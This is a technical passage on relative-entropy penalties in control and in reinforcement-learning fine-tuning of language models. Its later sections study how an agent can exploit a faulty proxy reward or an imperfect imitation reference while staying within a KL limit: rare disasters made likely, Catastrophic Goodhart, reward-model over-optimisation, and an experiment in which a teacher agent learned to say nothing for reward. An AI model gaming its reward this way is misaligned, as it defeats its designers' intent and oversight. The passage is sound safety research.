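In the one-step problem, the criterion is infinite for every action when θ is at or below Qσ². If the adversary shifts the mean of the noise by w, he incurs a penalty of θw²/(2σ²) and, for large w, adds about ½Qw² to the controller's cost. When θ is below Qσ², the added cost grows faster than the penalty, so he can increase the criterion without limit by increasing w. Stanford University's lecture slides *Linear exponential quadratic regulator* call this "neurotic breakdown".

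Over several steps, an early push also affects later costs, so the controller needs a higher θ. Keep all the constants at 1 and charge ½x² + ½u² at every step. The weight on x² in the cost-to-go starts at P = 1 for the last state and grows backwards according to

P_new = 1 + 1/(1 + 1/P − 1/θ).

A finite solution requires θ > P at every step. θ must therefore exceed 1 for one step and about 1.71 for two, and the threshold approaches 2 as the horizon grows. At θ = 1.9, the problem has a finite solution over two steps but not over three. *Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) gives the general condition that, at every step, θ must exceed the largest eigenvalue of the product of the cost-to-go matrix and the noise covariance.

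The breakdown point also has a meaning in H-infinity control, where engineers make no assumption about the distribution of disturbances and instead bound the ratio of the resulting cost to the energy of the disturbance. Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000) prove in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints* that the linear-quadratic problem has a solution if and only if a corresponding H-infinity problem does. The breakdown point is therefore the smallest bound on the cost-to-energy ratio that any controller can guarantee. In the one-step example, if the system starts on target, a push with energy w²/(2σ²) causes a cost of ½Qw², so the ratio is Qσ².

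Petersen starts from a limit rather than a penalty, and lets the limit grow with the size of the control signal. This suits an engineer who isn't sure how strongly the system responds. If the true response differs from the model by up to some percentage, a larger control signal produces a larger error and so a larger relative entropy. A fixed limit would exclude such errors when the control signal is large. In Petersen's simulated example, a standard controller does slightly better than the cautious one if the model is right, but much worse over the full range of errors that the engineer allowed for.

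However, a relative-entropy set can include errors that the engineer doesn't expect. In another of Petersen's examples, the cost is half the square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected cost is 0.5. If only the mean can be wrong, by at most 1, the worst expected cost is 1. The smallest relative-entropy limit that includes all those errors is 0.5 nats. With that limit, the worst expected cost is 1.57, because the set also includes distributions with a larger variance.

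### Both penalties in one equation

Grau-Moya and colleagues combine the two readings for an agent that has a default policy and also doubts its model. Let ρ(a|s) be its default probability of action a in state s, and μ(m) its weight on model m. R_m(s,a) is the expected reward under model m, T_m(s′|s,a) is the probability of the next state, and γ is the discount factor. In terms of λ and θ, their equation is

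F(s) = λ log Σ ρ(a|s) exp(G(s,a)/λ),

G(s,a) = −θ log Σ μ(m) exp(−[R_m(s,a) + γ Σ T_m(s′|s,a) F(s′)]/θ).

The second line gives the value of each action with the adversary present, and the first describes the choice among the actions, with a penalty for departing from the default. The adversary changes the weights on the models but not the randomness within each model. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution if γ is below 1, and that an agent can find it by starting with any guess for F and repeatedly substituting the result back into the equation.

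Suppose an agent chooses once between a sure payoff of 0.45 and a gamble, and the reference distribution gives each option probability 1/2. The agent gives equal weight to two models, one in which the gamble is worth 1 and one in which it is worth 0.

| λ | θ | Value of the gamble | Chance of taking it | What the equation becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Infinite | 0.5 | 100% | Bayesian planning |
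| Near 0 | 1.06 | 0.386 | 0% | Multiplier preferences over models |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | 0 | 0% | Planning for the worst model |
| 0.1 | Infinite | 0.5 | 62% | The free-energy rule |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.386 | 35% | Both penalties |
| 0.1 | −1.06 | 0.614 | 84% | A bounded optimist |
| Infinite | Any | – | 50% | Pure habit |

With λ near zero and only one model, the equation reduces to the standard Bellman equation.

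Ortega and Braun had earlier derived a similar nested formula in which the environment tilts the distribution over outcomes. If θ in their formula is negative and equal to −λ, the two steps merge into a single tilt over actions and outcomes, so the agent treats the environment's moves as its own. Todorov's controller does the same, which is right only if the controller really can change the outcome by incurring the penalty. A lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.01 has an expected payoff of 0.1, but at λ = 1 the merged formula values it at log(0.99 + 0.01e¹⁰), or about 5.4. That is a fair price for someone who can change the odds of winning for a penalty of 1 per nat, but absurd for anyone else.

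Kappen's problem keeps its linearity when an adversary is added, provided the adversary acts through the same noise as the controller. The adversary adds νJ′²/(2θ) to the Bellman equation, and the squared terms cancel as before once λ/(1 − λ/θ) replaces λ. Dvijotham and Todorov develop games of this kind. In their example, a car gains most from parking on a high, steep hill, where a small push can send it rolling down, and gains less on a lower, gentler hill. The controller divides its time about evenly between the hills when there is no adversary, but favours the gentler hill when there is one. If θ falls below λ, the adversary's penalty per nat is smaller than the controller's, and the most likely paths lead towards high costs instead of low ones.

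### Fixed and moving references in reinforcement learning

Agents in reinforcement learning usually can't change the randomness in their environment, so the penalty applies only to their actions. This gives Grau-Moya's equation with infinite θ. Much depends on whether the reference policy stays fixed or changes as the agent learns.

With a fixed reference π₀, the best policy for a single choice is proportional to π₀(a) exp(U(a)/λ), however long training lasts. Now suppose the agent replaces the reference with its latest policy after every update. Each update multiplies the probabilities by exp(U/λ) again, so after k updates the policy is proportional to

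π₀(a) exp(kU(a)/λ).

After k updates, a moving reference gives the same policy that a fixed reference would give at a rate of λ/k. At λ = 1.06, the chance of choosing an action worth 1 over one worth 0 rises from 50 to 72 percent after one update, 87 percent after two and 99 percent after five. A moving reference therefore slows changes in the policy without limiting how far it can eventually get from the original reference.

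Trust-region methods use a moving reference, the agent's old policy. The agent estimates how good a new policy would be from actions that the old one took, and the estimate becomes unreliable if the two differ much. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) limited the average relative entropy of each update to 0.01 nats in its experiments. It used KL(old‖new), the reverse of the order used here, but the two directions almost agree for such small steps. Proximal policy optimisation (Schulman and other colleagues, 2017) is a simpler method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update, commonly 20 percent.

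### Fine-tuning a language model

Developers of language models often use both kinds of reference. They start with a model π_ref that has learned to predict text, then train it to earn a higher reward r(y) for its responses y to a prompt. Clipping or a trust region limits each update, while a penalty of λ per nat keeps the model near π_ref throughout. The ideal solution is the exponential tilt

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

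Suppose the starting model gives one of three responses to a prompt.

| Response | Reward | Starting model | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 40% | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 39% | 35% | 0.02% |
| C | 2 | 5% | 21% | 52% | 99.98% |

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*, interpret the tilt as a posterior distribution, with the starting model as the prior. Suppose rejection sampling is applied to the starting model's responses, accepting each with probability exp((r − 2)/λ), where r is the response's reward and 2 is the highest reward. The accepted responses then have the same distribution as the ideal model's responses.

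The training objective for any model π equals λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π*), by the identity behind the variational formula. Raising the objective therefore moves π closer to the posterior π*, a procedure statisticians call variational inference. Without the penalty, there is no posterior to approach, and any distribution over the highest-rewarded responses is optimal, including one that puts all its probability on a single response. Korbak and colleagues regard this collapse as a flaw in the objective itself.

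Text generation also meets Todorov's conditions. The state is the text so far, and the next token (a word or part of a word) fully determines the next state, so all the randomness comes from sampling the tokens. The desirability of a partial response is the average of exp(r/λ) over completions sampled from π_ref. The ideal probability of a token is its probability under π_ref times the desirability after the token, divided by the desirability before it. Computing this directly would require sampling many continuations for every candidate token, so developers train a model to approximate it.

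In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearrange the formula to express the reward as λ log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt, so a developer can fit π* to the comparisons without building a separate reward model.

### When developers keep the penalty

The case for a fixed reference is strongest when the reward is a learned model. Developers train a reward model on people's judgements of responses, which often come from a model close to π_ref. The reward model is less reliable for very different responses, and training can exploit its errors. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this reason no longer applies when a program checks the answers to mathematics problems, because the check works equally well however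 unusual the response is. They drop the penalty, which also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model during training.

This argument applies only to what the program checks. A correct answer can come with unreadable reasoning, and a model can lose skills that the mathematics problems don't require. A penalty for moving away from the starting model partly protects everything the reward leaves out.

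Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty in *DAPO* for a different reason. A model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so they see no need to keep it close. They still clip each update relative to a moving reference, but they no longer use a fixed one.

Other developers compromise by adjusting the penalty. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, keep it for long training runs but periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model. They note that many experiments without a penalty start from a base model, whereas theirs starts from a model that can already reason coherently and so has more ability to lose. If training reached the ideal solution before each replacement, using k references in succession at rate λ would be equivalent to keeping the first reference throughout at rate λ/k. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model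 (2025) describes varying the strength of the penalty by subject, with a weak penalty or none sometimes working better in mathematics.

Dropping the penalty may also change the final model less than expected. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates supplied answers. At similar performance on a new task, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less of their earlier abilities. How much a model forgot closely followed its relative entropy from the starting model, measured on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning reweights responses the model already gives, so among the many solutions to a task it tends to find one close to the starting model, even without a penalty.

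## What a small relative entropy does and does not guarantee

Suppose an agent maximises a proxy utility U, while its designers care about a true utility V. To limit the damage, the designers keep the agent's distribution q within ε nats of a reference p that they trust. If V always lies in a range of width R, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the average of V under q is at most R√(ε/2) below its average under p, however bad the proxy is. With V between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.1 nats, the largest possible fall is about 0.22, as in the coin example.

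This is useful protection against ordinary mistakes. It is much weaker against catastrophes, because a single terrible outcome makes R enormous.

### How likely a rare event can become

Let A be an event with probability a under the reference, such as the agent deleting a customer's files, and let b be its probability under q. Someone who sees only whether A happened has no more evidence for telling q from p than someone who sees everything. Therefore

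ε ≥ KL(q‖p) ≥ b log(b/a) + (1−b) log[(1−b)/(1−a)].

The right-hand side equals b log(1/a) + (1−b) log[1/(1−a)] − H(b), where H(b) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability b. The middle term is never negative and H(b) is at most log 2, so

b ≤ (ε + log 2)/log(1/a).

For a one-in-a-million event and a limit of 1 nat, this bound is 12.3 percent. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 9.5 percent, which the agent reaches by multiplying the probability of every outcome in A by about 95,000. The limit permits this because relative entropy averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and log 95,000 is only 11.5.

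Making the event rarer under the reference helps little. A one-in-a-trillion event can still reach a probability of 4.3 percent. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a relative-entropy penalty keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference. This is true only when ε is small compared with log(1/a).

The 9.5 percent is a worst case, because the agent has no reason to make A more likely unless doing so raises the proxy score. But designers who knew which disasters raised the score could correct the proxy.

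### Capping the probability ratio instead

A stricter rule limits the ratio q(x)/p(x) for every outcome x, rather than the average of its logarithm. If the ratio is never more than k, then q(A) is at most k·p(A) for any event A. Capping the logarithm at 1 nat everywhere means k = e, so an event with a one-in-a-million probability under p has a probability below three in a million under q.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that follows this rule, in a 2016 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by the proxy, then draws from the top 1/k of the reference distribution. Its relative entropy from the reference is exactly log k.

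For any nonnegative cost function, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most k times that of the reference distribution. A designer who wants this guarantee without knowing the cost function has to cap every action's probability at k times its reference probability, since any single action might carry all the cost. The best policy under this cap gives as much probability as possible to the highest-ranked actions, which is what a quantilizer does.

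The table compares the two kinds of limit when the proxy has a normal distribution under the reference. The last column gives the highest probability that each limit allows for an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference.

| Limit | Highest gain in proxy utility | One-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat on average | 1.41 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| 1 nat for every outcome | 1.02 | 0.0003% |
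| 10 nats on average | 4.47 | 76% |
| 10 nats for every outcome | 4.14 | 2.2% |

The ratio cap gives up fairly little performance when good actions are only moderately rare, but a great deal when they are as rare as the disasters. If the reference solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, an agent capped at k = e solves it less than three times in a million. Raising k to 100,000 would allow a success rate of 10 percent, but it would also allow one-in-a-million disasters to happen 10 percent of the time.

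The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions, because the ratios multiply. With k = e, fourteen decisions allow a combined ratio of 1.2 million, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million sequence of actions certain.

Best-of-n sampling, a common way to improve a language model's answers, has a built-in ratio cap. The developer draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so the chance of a response in A is at most na. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the relative entropy of best-of-n sampling from the reference as log n − (n−1)/n. At n = 60,000 this is about 10 nats, but a response with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference still has at most a 6 percent chance of being chosen. Another policy with the same relative entropy could produce that response 76 percent of the time.

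### Unlimited proxy utility at almost no relative entropy

A small relative entropy may not even limit the average of an unbounded proxy U. U is heavy-tailed if the probability a_t = p(U > t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, in which case log(1/a_t)/t goes to zero.

Pick any number M, and a threshold t larger than M. With probability 1 − M/t, the agent follows the reference. Otherwise it draws from the part of the reference where U exceeds t, a distribution whose relative entropy is log(1/a_t). Since relative entropy is convex, the mixture satisfies

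KL(q‖p) ≤ (M/t) log(1/a_t),

which goes to zero as t grows. If μ is the average of U under the reference, its average under the mixture is at least (1 − M/t)μ + M, which approaches μ + M. As M can be any number, expected utility can be as high as one likes at a relative entropy as small as one likes.

For example, suppose p(U > t) = 1/t² for t above 1, so the average of U is 2. If the agent picks outcomes with U above 1,000 in 1 percent of its choices, the average rises to 22 and the relative entropy is 0.08 nats. If it picks outcomes with U above a million in one choice in 100,000, the average is again 22, but the relative entropy is only 0.00015 nats.

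Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply this to a faulty proxy in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and assume that X makes the proxy heavy-tailed while V is light-tailed. As the relative entropy goes to zero, the average of V must return to its reference value, because V has finite exponential moments. But some policies still get arbitrarily high proxy reward, all of it from error. This result doesn't require V and X to be independent, and it covers language models, since a suitable policy can produce any distribution over complete responses.

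The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Under the penalty form, Kwa and colleagues think reward and relative entropy are more likely to grow together, perhaps along with true utility. They are more worried about developers who hold relative entropy at a target. An agent can then gain a lot of reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and may let the quality of its ordinary behavior fall to keep relative entropy at the target.

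Bounding the reward prevents the problem in its strict form, but sometimes it also removes differences that matter. Trading profits, for example, are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards would treat a large loss and a ruinous one as the same.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a chat model. A search for adversarial text found a response that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. Using it 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a relative entropy of 13 nats. These results are somewhat reassuring, but 16,000 samples give little evidence about responses rarer than one in 16,000, which an agent allowed 10 nats of relative entropy can make common.

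### When the errors are light-tailed

The penalty is much easier to justify when V and X are independent and both have finite exponential averages. Because the weight exp(U/λ) is exp(V/λ) times exp(X/λ), the agent then tilts V exactly as it would if the proxy had no error. Lowering λ always raises the average of V, and Kwa and colleagues prove that this average grows without limit if V has no upper bound. The error's only effect is that some of the relative entropy goes toward raising X instead of V. If V and X are normal with equal variances, the true gain at any ε is 71 percent of what a perfect proxy would give.

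This explains why errors might do no harm, but not why developers need a strong penalty, since under these assumptions a weaker one is always better for V.

A penalty matters more when the size of the error depends on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V, yet stronger optimisation doesn't keep raising V. In a variant, true utility eventually falls. Let V be standard normal under the reference. The proxy equals V when V is above −1, but for worse responses it includes normal noise with a standard deviation of 2.

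| Relative entropy (nats) | Average proxy utility | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 1.29 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 1.57 | 0.72 |
| 2.4 | 2.66 | 0.50 |
| 7.9 | 5.78 | −0.63 |

A mild tilt mostly favours good responses, but a strong one favours bad responses whose proxy scores are far too high, because the scores of bad responses are more spread out. The designers could use a limit of about 1 nat to stop the agent close to its best point if they knew where that point was.

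### Over-optimisation in trained models

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. To avoid paying for human judgements, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses. Then they optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

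With d for the square root of relative entropy, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at a quarter of the relative entropy at which the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using values of n up to 1,000, or 6 nats, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

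Gao and colleagues' results also show that we can learn little from relative entropy alone. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher relative entropy than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also a higher one before the gold score fell. Adding a relative entropy penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given relative entropy, but not the gold score. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

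Independent normal noise can't explain the fall in the gold score, because true quality would still rise with the proxy. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality, as in the table above, because the open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits models trained directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

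Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theory, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. An agent that learns from M comparisons and stays within K nats of the reference can then gain at most

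σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2sM)}),

where s is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first part holds because an agent with K nats can't gain more than σ√(2K) from a normal reward, even with a perfect proxy. The second holds because the agent can't do better than pick the best of the responses it has learned about, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number.

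To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could produce on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in best-of-n scores, compared with 80.3 percent for the square root of M. Log M explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Reweighting the sampled responses by an exponential tilt gave similar results.

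More data justifies only a slightly looser limit. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats. If every response is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling by only 37 percent. The assumption of a normal distribution matters because it rules out the heavy tails that worry Kwa and colleagues. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes a different model, in which an agent uses a misspecified objective to choose from a very large set of outcomes, and the result is catastrophic with high probability.

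### Chi-squared penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that relative entropy is the wrong measure of how far one can trust a learned reward. Developers train the reward model on responses from the reference, so they know at best its average squared error there. Let e(x) be its error on response x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under a new policy q satisfies

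E_q|e| ≤ √(E_p[(q/p)²] × E_p[e²]).

The first factor under the root is one plus twice the chi-squared divergence, defined here as ½ Σ (q−p)²/p. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 under the reference, a policy at a chi-squared divergence of 1 has an average error of at most 0.17. A policy at a relative entropy of 1 nat could have an average error of 9.5, if all the error occurs in an event that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference and the policy raises that probability to 9.5 percent. A chi-squared limit of 1 would keep the event's probability below 0.15 percent.

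Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared term to the usual relative entropy penalty. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy under relative entropy alone can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/λ). The added term limits that factor to roughly 1 + R/λ.

One example from Huang and colleagues has a safe action worth 0.5, which the reference takes half the time, and a worthless action that it takes almost as often. Two rare actions have a probability of 1/(2n) each, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. In n comparisons of two responses, neither rare action appears about 14 percent of the time, and the reward model may then prefer the wrong one. If it does, with n = 10,000 and λ = 0.11, the relative-entropy penalty gives the bad rare action a probability of about 1 percent. Halving λ raises this to about 47 percent, while the combined penalty keeps it near 0.05 percent even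 at the lower λ. A well-chosen λ works in this small example, but a modest mistake in choosing it can make the bad action far more likely. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that the relative-entropy penalty can fail at every λ.

They then trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise posts, and compared their method with direct preference optimisation, which uses relative entropy alone. GPT-4o judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline.

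| λ | Passes through the data | Combined penalty | Relative entropy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Performance clearly degrades less under the combined penalty when λ is weak or training is long. Its best result is not clearly better, since the two results in the first row differ by less than the margin of error. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the combined penalty is stronger at the same λ and kept the model closer to the reference in relative entropy too.

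### A reference that permits bad behaviour

The discussion so far has assumed that the reference is safe, but developers usually have only a model that imitates people they trust. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent can be close to the imitation without being close to the people. Suppose an employee never reveals a password, but a model trained on her work gives a 1 percent chance that she will. The relative entropy of her behaviour from the model is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero relative entropy from the model but infinite relative entropy from the employee.

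They expect the problem to persist even in an ideal imitator. Such a system would apply Bayes' rule to every policy that a computer program can describe, halving a policy's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. Some of these programs imitate people until something unprecedented happens, then maximise the proxy. Past data provides no evidence against them, because they have so far made the same predictions as a program that always imitates people. If describing the switch takes D extra bits, an agent that follows such a program after the event incurs a total relative entropy of at most about D bits, however long it continues. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

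In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the language model Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They first tried a fixed penalty rate, but it was either too weak to stop a high-reward strategy or too strong for the agent to learn anything. They then switched to a hard limit on relative entropy of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

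With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each of its silences counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the relative entropy came from the first few empty replies, because after those, silence was predictable. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5, rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent.

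A limit of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always show a behaviour that the reference shows once in 22,000 conversations, even though it is only about 0.04 nats per token over a 256-token conversation. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total relative entropy rather than the amount per token. They doubt that real teachers fall silent even once in 22,000 conversations, so the agent was probably exploiting an error in the imitation. The experiment shows an agent switching permanently to behaviour that its reference rarely shows while staying within a modest limit. Falling silent is not catastrophic, though, and the experiment doesn't test their claim that the most rewarding policies tend to be simple.

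The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the trusted person that the data leave plausible. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible models is correct, the reference never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any limit on relative entropy from the reference then also applies to relative entropy from her, so the agent can't do anything she would never do.

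Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with an ensemble of models, but are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible. The rare-event bound would apply even to an exact version. If the trusted person makes a terrible mistake once in a million decisions, an agent whose policy is within 1 nat of hers could still make it 9.5 percent of the time.
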